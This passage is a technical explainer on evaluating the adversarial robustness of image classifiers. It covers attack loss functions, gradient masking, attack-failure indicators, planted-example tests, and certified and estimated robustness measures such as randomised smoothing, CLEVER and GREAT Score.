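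Ma and colleagues based their Margin Decomposition attack on this observation. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack either raises the wrong logit or lowers the true one, alternating between restarts. For the remaining 80, it uses the full margin loss. On six of the 17 CIFAR-10 defences they tested, it brought accuracy more than 2 points lower than the best of the other untargeted attacks did. The table shows the accuracy of four of these six under attack, with standard adversarial training for comparison.

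| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Margin Decomposition | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.53% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 37.29% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 38.55% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 35.94% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.52% |

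On the first four defences, the margin loss did no better than cross-entropy, so avoiding softmax did not help. An evaluator using either loss would have ranked all four defences above standard adversarial training, although all are less robust.

The last column shows that targeted DLR overcomes most of the problem. Ma and colleagues' ensemble of their own attacks beat AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points on any model and did slightly worse on two. So imbalanced gradients are a good reason not to rely on one untargeted run, but they give little reason to doubt AutoAttack.

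The same paper directly tests label smoothing, which Mosbach and colleagues left out of their study of logit pairing. Smoothing an undefended network's labels raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 10.86%, but its accuracy under Margin Decomposition was still 0.00%. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under Margin Decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. None of the apparent gain was therefore real, and saturation cannot explain it. Ma and colleagues suspect that smoothing makes the wrong classes' logits so uniform that their gradients become too small to guide the attack.

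### Cross-entropy with the scale removed

Cross-entropy doesn't depend on logit scale if the attack rescales the logits at every step. Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE, which divides the logits by the current gap between the top two and then computes cross-entropy as usual. The attack treats the gap as a fixed number when it takes the gradient. For example, the logits (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.41. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either.

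Yu and Xu had picked a rescaled gap of 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the gap that keeps rounding error smallest relative to the gradient. With $\Delta$ for the original gap, $t$ for the rescaled one and $p_1$ for the top class's probability after rescaling, the attack should maximize

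$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_1)$$

as long as the model is still right. A large $t$ makes $1 - p_1$ tiny, and a small $t$ shrinks the first factor, so the best value lies in between. With two classes it is always about 1.28. With more classes it depends on the logits, and the new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates it before each step.

The paper compares the losses in 100-step PGD attacks. These are four of its CIFAR-10 results, alongside AutoAttack's, which takes at least 4,900 steps. The first network is the one whose logits Croce and Hein divided by up to 1,000.

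| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

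Rescaled cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy on every CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, and on most it came within half a point of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. T-MIFPE, which uses the theoretical gap, improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on CIFAR-10 and was slightly weaker on both ImageNet models. As in Yu and Xu's earlier experiments, something other than reduced rounding error may explain the gains on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

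Scale invariance does not fully explain the results in two of the rows. On the level-set network, the margin loss did better than DLR, although only DLR is formally scale-invariant. On the network trained with MMA, Ding and colleagues' method, none of the losses came within 7 points of AutoAttack.

A loss that depends on scale can even be the strongest choice for a well-behaved model. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

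$$L_{\text{pm}} = \max_{i \ne y} p_i - p_y$$

Its gradient is a weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which is spread over all the wrong classes, and a targeted cross-entropy gradient, which concentrates on the leading wrong class. Xie and colleagues report that, on 29 models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboards, an attack using this loss consistently outperformed other single attacks, including ones that used DLR and MIFPE.

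Those models were a favourable test of the probability margin because they had already ranked highly under AutoAttack, so saturation is unlikely to account for much of their measured robustness. On a saturated model, the probability margin would fail as cross-entropy does. For the logits (5, 3, 1) the margin is −0.75, but for (500, 300, 100) it rounds to −1 and its gradient rounds to zero. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model would be safer starting with DLR or MIFPE.

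### Defences that defeat every objective

Some defences have unreliable gradients that no choice of loss can fix. A randomised defence may give different logits each time it processes the same image, so a gradient from one run can point the wrong way for the next. Croce and Hein dealt with this by averaging 20 gradients before each step. In all nine tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack then found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases. Cross-entropy did better than DLR in all nine. FAB is unsuitable for such models because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again.

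Non-differentiable defences cause a similar difficulty. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues whose activation function has sudden jumps, so the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the network's output a short distance away. The targeted DLR attack left the network with 32.34% accuracy and FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, left only 20.44%. AutoAttack's four components together reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the reported 52.4%. On this network, combining different kinds of attack helped more than using a scale-free loss.

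That variety isn't always enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence whose developers had cited its human-interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time, but an attack designed for this defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. The stronger attack adapted existing techniques to the model, which a fixed set of attacks can't do, whatever objectives it uses.

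Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack also does not show how many errors it has missed. They assembled sets of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation. Across a range of perturbation budgets, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences for $L_\infty$ and on at least 12 for $L_2$. The comparison somewhat favours the new sets, because AutoAttack is built to test one budget at a time.

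## How can an evaluator tell a failed attack from a robust model?

An attack with a well-chosen objective can still miss errors, and its success rate doesn't show how many. An evaluator therefore has to test the attack as well as the model. The evaluator can look for results that a working attack could not produce, examine the attack's progress step by step, or check whether the attack can find a planted error.

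### Results that a working attack cannot produce

Carlini and colleagues list several basic tests:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and a smaller step size may help.
- A larger perturbation budget should never help the defender, as it appeared to in DEEPSEC's results.
- An attack with no budget limit should succeed on every image, since the attacker could simply swap in a picture of another class.
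- An attack that sees only the predicted label should not beat one that uses gradients, because the second attacker has all the information the first has.

A saturated model can pass the first two tests. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network described earlier, thirty steps did slightly better than one. When every gradient is zero, a larger budget only adds more random noise, which may cause a few more errors. The unlimited attack is more likely to expose the fault if it starts from the unaltered image, because the noise in a random start may be enough to fool the model. In the 2026 paper on election systems mentioned earlier, an unlimited attack showed that cross-entropy was failing.

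Developers can also misread the results. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence based on error-correcting codes that kept nearly 40% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can make every image the same grey and no model can do better than guess. The developers saw accuracy fall as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. The attack had failed because of a numerically unstable chain of logarithms. Tramèr and colleagues removed it, switched to the margin loss and targeted every wrong class with several restarts. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

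Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, adding steps exposed many more errors, but not all of them. The ensemble's developers had run ten steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More steps made no further difference, so the attack had converged by the doubling test. Three restarts per image then lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5% and, after a few repeats, to 0%.

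### Why label-only attacks test the confidence signal

The Boundary Attack, a well-known label-only attack, starts from an image that the model misclassifies and tries small random moves towards the original image. It keeps a move only if the model still misclassifies the image, so it gradually follows the decision boundary to an adversarial example close to the original.

The label-only attack doesn't use confidence. Multiplying the model's logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted labels, so with the same random moves the attack ends at the same image, but PGD's result may change completely. If the label-only attack finds an error within the budget where PGD found none, PGD missed that error despite having more information.

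Attacks that use the model's scores but not its gradients are a less direct test than label-only attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can block some score-based attacks by thresholding its outputs, whereas a label-only attack gives the defence fewer ways to interfere.

The evaluator should compare the two attacks image by image, because PGD may fool the model more often overall but still miss errors that the label-only attack finds.

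If a label-only attack also fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries, and that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks. If the label-only attack succeeds where PGD failed, PGD may have failed because of the scale of the logits or because it ran for too few steps. To help separate these causes, an evaluator can divide the logits by a temperature, as Raina and colleagues did for text classifiers, and rerun PGD. If accuracy drops sharply, logit scale was at least part of the problem.

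Transferring adversarial examples from another model takes less computation but is a weaker attack. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Transfer attacks could still disprove a claim as high as the 94% accuracy under PGD that Xuan and colleagues reported for training at temperature 100.

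### Six indicators from the attack's path

The basic tests compare final results, while *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines the loss and the sequence of images an attack produces. It defines six failures, each with a suggested remedy and an indicator that a program can compute.

| Failure | When the indicator triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The input gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Substitute a simple derivative for the faulty component |
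| Stochastic gradients | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Implementation error | The attack's last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Non-converging attack | The last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or a different step size |
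| Non-adaptive attack | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unreachable misclassification | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

An implementation error can make an evaluator record a successful attack as a failure. The attack finds an adversarial example but moves past it and returns a later image that is not adversarial. Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe this error as a separate kind of failure, and they found it in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries, including CleverHans.

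Two of the indicators need a formula. For stochastic gradients, let $L_0$ be the loss at the original image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ the losses at $s = 100$ randomly changed copies, each within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001. The indicator triggers when

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right) \ge 0.1$$

For convergence, their attack minimizes a loss, and $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ is the lowest value it has reached by step $i$ out of $n$. The indicator triggers when

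$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}} \ge 0.01$$

If the lowest loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, then $D$ is 0.4/8, or 5%, and the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

Logit scale can affect $V$ when the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose the true class in a two-class model leads by 1 logit, and a tiny change to the image typically moves that lead by 0.02 in either direction. The loss then changes by about 1.7%, and the indicator doesn't trigger. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the lead to 10 and the typical movement to 0.2, so the loss changes by about 20%. The indicator now triggers, although the model makes the same decisions.

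A fully saturated model has the opposite problem, because its loss doesn't change. In the appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure*, the distilled network scores 0.00000 on both $V$ and $D$, so its loss looks perfectly smooth and the attack looks fully converged. Only the zero gradient and the failure of the unlimited attack revealed the problem. If rounding has distorted the gradient without reducing it to zero, the zero-gradient indicator won't trigger either.

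### How far did accuracy fall after correction?

Pintor and colleagues reproduced the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then applied the remedies that the indicators suggested. The figures are accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Indicators that triggered | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Shattered gradients, unreachable misclassification | 95% | 1% |
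| k-winners-take-all | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 77% | 1% |
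| JPEG compression | Shattered gradients, non-adaptive attack | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. This is encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues set their thresholds using the same models, and researchers already knew that six of the seven original evaluations were flawed. The only new finding was the flaw in the evaluation of deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" class to a network.

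Computing the attack's loss from the logits instead of the softmax output corrected the evaluation of distillation. In Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples, the problem was less obviously connected to confidence. The paper used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 when a model is unsure, but is often 0.00001 or less when it is confident. Without the sign, an attack on a confident model hardly changes the input. The paper reported that its attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. That gap was a warning, because the two losses usually give results within a few points of each other.

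Switching to a scale-free loss would have corrected not every one of the seven evaluations, but only some of them. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, the attack used in AutoAttack, with cross-entropy and with the scale-free DLR loss. The distilled network's accuracy under attack was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. For deep neural rejection, it was 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. DLR did worse there because the model's scores were often nearly equal, which made the loss's denominator extremely small.

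They then tested six more published defences with APGD. For every model, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for some of them. With cross-entropy, the indicator triggered on four of ten images for Carmon and colleagues' model, but the best single attack in Schwinn and colleagues' comparison lowered its accuracy by less than two points. It triggered on only two of ten for Ding and colleagues' model, but AutoAttack lowered that model's accuracy by about eight points. The number of images that trigger the indicator is therefore a poor guide to how much a robustness figure is inflated.

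RobustBench uses a simpler warning, flagging a model if its robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under AutoAttack's gradient-based components. Pintor and colleagues object that black-box attacks such as Square Attack require a lot of computation and may also miss the errors, so the absence of a flag is not strong evidence that the gradient-based attacks worked.

### Planting an adversarial example

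An evaluator can get more direct evidence by giving the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann and colleagues alter the defended network so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the budget. For each image, they follow these steps:

1. Make many slightly changed copies of the image inside the permitted region, and one or a few copies at its edge.
2. Run all of these through the network up to its last layer and record the features.
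3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner copies, and one for the copies at the edge.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the unaltered image.

If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the image. Otherwise, every copy at the edge is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so an attack that finds none has missed examples that exist. Since most of the network is unchanged, the attack has probably missed errors in the original classifier too.

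The new layer's logits have to be on the same scale as the original ones. If the original logits were in the thousands and the new ones were near 1, an attack on cross-entropy could succeed on the altered network and still fail on the original. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the new layer's weights to match the original logit range.

The test also needs to be suitably difficult. The usual setting of 999 inner copies and one copy at the edge may leave only a small region that fools the classifier, and even a good attack could miss it. If the region is too large, random guessing will find it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They then compare the attack with random sampling. If the attack does no better, its success on the test is not evidence that it works well.

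For defences that also try to detect adversarial examples, the planted image must pass the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still succeed if the detector rarely rejects anything, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test. A reliable attack must pass both the original test and this one, in which it has to find an image that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring the attack to succeed on at least 95%. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. For one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model's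 behaviour changed during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect test score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1%.

### What passing does not prove

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label instead of making the prediction differ from the true label. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network is always correct before the attack. In the other evaluation, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

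Reducing the problem to two classes hides other faults. With two classes, any increase in cross-entropy moves the model closer to a wrong answer, but with more classes, the loss can be higher at an image the model classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies, as in the earlier examples. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy could therefore pass the planted test and still miss errors in the original model. The test also can't show whether an attack chooses good target classes, because there is only one wrong class to choose.

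A failed test means that a stronger attack might lower the robustness figure further, but it doesn't prove that the figure is far too high. For four of the thirteen defences, even the improved attacks failed the test, although they had already lowered measured accuracy drastically.

### Where automatic checks run out

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, nearly all of which the developers had tested with attacks supposedly adapted to them. No single strategy worked on every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

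One of the thirteen defences gives each class a fixed target point. The network maps an image to a list of numbers and predicts the class whose target point is nearest. (SoftRmax, described earlier, uses similar anchor points.) To test the defence with standard attacks, its developers used the negative distance to each target point as that class's logit, then applied softmax and cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so softmax was saturated.

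Dividing the logits by a large constant, the usual remedy, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. An evaluator might have stopped there, believing the scale problem was solved. Tramèr and colleagues instead examined how the model makes its decision. They dropped softmax and directly reduced the squared distance to a wrong class's target point. Trying each wrong class in turn, this attack lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

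The original evaluation of this defence also failed Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic test, so the test could have shown that the attack was too weak, but it would not have supplied the better loss. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it.

### An order for the checks

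Cheap checks should come first, especially those that can make later results meaningless. Tests of a particular attack should wait until that attack is final. This suggests the following order:

1. **Inspect the loss on about ten images.** Look for zero gradients, large logit gaps and a noisy loss, and rerun a short attack at several temperatures. If the loss gives no useful direction, a long attack will waste computing time.
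2. **Run an unlimited attack on the same images.** Pintor and colleagues leave this until other checks have found nothing, but it costs little on ten images and can expose saturation that the gradient check misses.
3. **Run the full attack and check its path.** Keep the best image from every run, double the number of steps, add restarts, and plot accuracy against the budget. These checks catch ordinary mistakes before anyone spends time designing a new attack.
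4. **Run a label-only attack on some of the images that survived.** It is slow, but any error it finds proves that the gradient attack missed something, and it can't be misled by confidence.
5. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Write a loss that matches how the model decides, including any rule for rejecting inputs. The earlier results show which images to study and which explanations are still possible.
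6. **Run the planted-example test on the final attack.** The test requires a new classifier for every image, and its result applies only to the attack tested, so any later change to the attack means running it again.

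## What should be reported in place of average confidence?

The main figure in a robustness evaluation should be the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack, because it depends on the model's decisions and not on its confidence. This figure omits information such as how the model does at other perturbation budgets and how many errors the attacks missed, so researchers have proposed other measures to supplement or replace it. A simple test of any such measure is to multiply one model's logits by 100, which shouldn't change the model's rank.

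### The worst case over attacks

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. One attack fools it on images 1 to 3, and another fools it on images 4 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, so the average is also 70%. But an attacker who tries both fools the model on six images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. A third attack might lower that bound further.

DEEPSEC averaged over attacks, which hides this. Reporting only the most effective attack hides it too, because that would also give 70% here. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack, restart and target class.

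A defence tested with two attacks tends to look more robust than the same defence tested with ten. Rescaling the logits can also change the measured ranking of defences, if it disables a cross-entropy attack and no other attack in the set finds the errors that the cross-entropy attack then misses.

RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and neighbouring models on the leaderboard can be almost tied. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) reproduces part of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $L_2$ attacks, where two models have robust accuracies of 78.80% and 78.79%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

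The choice of test images also affects how models rank. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by their accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 random images and repeated this 100 times. These rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking on all 50,000 images, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Accuracy at every budget

Each RobustBench list also uses a single budget, so it doesn't show how robust accuracy changes with the budget. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on image $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if it is wrong already. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$. Plotting that share against $\epsilon$ gives a curve that starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

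Two models' curves can cross. Suppose each model has five test images:

| | Smallest perturbations | Accuracy at budget 0.3 | Accuracy at budget 0.7 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Model F | 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Model F is better at the small budget and model E at the large one. E has the better median, and F has a slightly better mean. All of these figures are correct, but an evaluator who publishes only one of them determines which model looks better. The effect may be milder with real models. When Li and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at $L_2$ budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9485.

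The mean equals the area under the whole curve, so it mixes ordinary accuracy with robustness. If the attack fails on some images, the evaluator must either count them as infinitely robust, which makes the mean infinite, or drop them, which has the same flaw as ACAC of averaging over successes only. The median stays finite as long as more than half the images have finite values, because infinite values go to the end of the sorted list.

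A weak attack finds larger perturbations than necessary, which raises the whole curve. Temperature affects only an attack's chance of finding $d(x)$, not $d(x)$ itself.

### Ranking attacks by how close they come to the best result

Researchers can also use curves to compare attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, gives each attack the same models and images and at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary attack can take 1,000 steps within this limit, because each step uses a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Counting passes instead of steps matters because some attacks run restarts or tune their own settings within what counts as one step.

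The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run, even if the attack returns a worse one. For attacks that need a fixed budget, such as PGD, it searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

For every image, the benchmark then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These values give a reference curve, and the score, called local optimality, measures how close an attack comes to it:

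$$\xi = \frac{a\,\epsilon_0 - A}{a\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $a$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to that budget. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0. An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models.

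Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the best perturbations found have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. One attack needs sizes 1, 2, 4 and 5. Then $\epsilon_0$ is 4, the area is 2.75 for the attack and 2.5 for the best perturbations, and the attack scores $(4 - 2.75)/(4 - 2.5) = 0.83$. If the fourth image needed at least 40, the score would rise to 0.99, although the attack would still need 4 rather than 3 on the third image. A few very robust images can make all the attacks look nearly optimal.

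Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. For $L_\infty$, the targeted version of APGD, the attack used in AutoAttack, scored highest on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). DDN scored highest for $L_2$ and σ-zero for $L_0$. No attack reached 100% on either data set, so even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that others found, which is another reason to combine attacks.

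Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_1$ budget, APGD's original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets.

On ImageNet with $L_\infty$, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library, which uses the scale-free DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which uses cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues point out this difference but don't report a test that changes only the loss. On CIFAR-10 the two versions did about equally well, so cross-entropy can't always be this harmful.

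The reference curve is only the best result from the attacks tested, so the best attack still scores well against it even if a defence defeats them all. Multiplying a model's logits by 100 could also change the ranking of attacks, because those that rely on cross-entropy would do worse on the scaled model.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, presents AttackBench as a way to choose an attack before testing a model, and points readers to a leaderboard that its developers keep updating. AttackBench therefore complements RobustBench, which ranks models. The attack sets that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026 are closer to a possible successor to AutoAttack, since they cover many budgets at once.

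### Guarantees from the margin

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the decision.

One such proof uses the margin and the Lipschitz constant of the logits. This constant, $L$, is the smallest number for which moving the image by an $L_2$ distance $r$ never moves the list of logits by more than $Lr$. The gap between two logits changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and in that case it changes by $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the list moves. A perturbation of size $r$ can therefore reduce the margin $m$ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, so the decision can't change within

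$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certified radius is $3/2.83$, or about 1.06. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the margin 300 and the constant 200, so the radius is the same. Dividing by $L$ also accounts for how quickly the logits can change, which the margin alone does not. In the earlier example of models C and D, one model had smaller margins but withstood larger perturbations, possibly because its logits changed more slowly.

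Computing $L$ exactly is infeasible for large networks, so evaluators use an upper bound, such as the one found by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. The guarantee still holds, but the bound can be so loose that a fairly robust model gets a radius near zero. Certified figures therefore favour networks that are easy to analyse.

Certificates and attacks are useful together because they give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. If a certificate covers 30% of the images at some budget, and 45% are still classified correctly after attacks at the same budget, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%.

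### Votes under random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without computing $L$, but it changes the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of many copies of the image, runs the original network on them, and returns the class predicted most often.

If the leading class wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class wins more than $p_B$, the answer can't change within an $L_2$ distance of

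$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, its values are 1.28 and −1.28. With noise of 0.25, the radius is $0.125 \times 2.56$, or about 0.32.

Both $p_A$ and $p_B$ are vote frequencies, not softmax outputs. A copy counts as one vote whether the network classifies it at 51% confidence or 99.9%, so softmax temperature has no effect. Temperature does matter in a variant that averages the copies' softmax probabilities, because one copy classified with high confidence can then outweigh two classified with low confidence.

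The evaluator must estimate the frequencies from a limited number of copies. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the evaluator can state with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at this noise level. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes but usually makes the votes less unanimous. If the noise doubles to 0.5 and the split worsens to 0.75 and 0.25, the radius is 0.34, hardly more than in the earlier example.

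The guarantee applies only to the classifier that adds noise and takes a vote, so a developer who certifies that version but deploys the original network has no guarantee.

### CLEVER estimates the missing constant

CLEVER, a score from 2018, tries to approximate a certified radius for any network without running an attack. It samples many random points near an image, measures the size of the gradient at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. It then divides the gap between the logits by this estimate, which takes the place of the Lipschitz constant. The result doesn't depend on logit scale, because rescaling the logits changes the gap and the gradients by the same factor.

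In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x \rceil}{c}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With $c = 255$, the function rounds each pixel to a level that an ordinary image file can store, so the network works almost exactly as before. But the function is flat except at its jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump, so every measured gradient is zero and the network gets an extremely high CLEVER robustness score.

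CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory does cover. He can make the chance of landing on a ramp as small as he likes, but for a real image this requires very narrow ramps. If each ramp took up a fifth of a step, as in his illustration, about 600 of the 3,072 pixel values in a random CIFAR-10 input would fall on ramps.

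A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), argues that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses logits, and that its many random points are likely to fall outside a small masked region around the image. Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses the staircase, which is flat across the whole input space. Using logits also doesn't help if units inside the network saturate, which Goodfellow lists as another way gradients can round to zero. The follow-up paper concedes that non-differentiable layers remain a concern.

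CLEVER can therefore pass the temperature test and still be badly wrong. Goodfellow's most practical complaint is that a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked.

### GREAT Score needs only the model's confidence

GREAT Score uses no gradients and no attack. Li and colleagues have a generative model, a program that produces synthetic images, create pictures of known classes, and they run the classifier once on each. An image $x$ of class $y$ contributes

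$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\left(p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x),\; 0\right)$$

where the $p$ values are the classifier's outputs, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The GREAT Score is the average over all the images, usually 500 of them. For one large CIFAR-10 network this took 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

The formula resembles NTE, DEEPSEC's gap between the two most probable classes, but it uses unattacked images, measures the lead of the true class, and multiplies that lead by 1.25. Like NTE, it changes with temperature. If the outputs come from softmax, an image with logits (2, 1, 0) whose true class is the first contributes 1.25 at temperature 0.1, 0.53 at temperature 1, and 0.04 at temperature 10.

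Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that the score is a certified lower bound on the average smallest $L_2$ perturbation, which can't be right. A classifier might get 90% of the generated images right, yet misclassify every image under some $L_2$ perturbation of size at most 0.5. Its average smallest perturbation is then at most 0.45. Multiplying its logits by a large enough number makes every correct image contribute almost 1.25, which raises the score to about 1.13. This doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so the supposed lower bound is now more than twice the true value.

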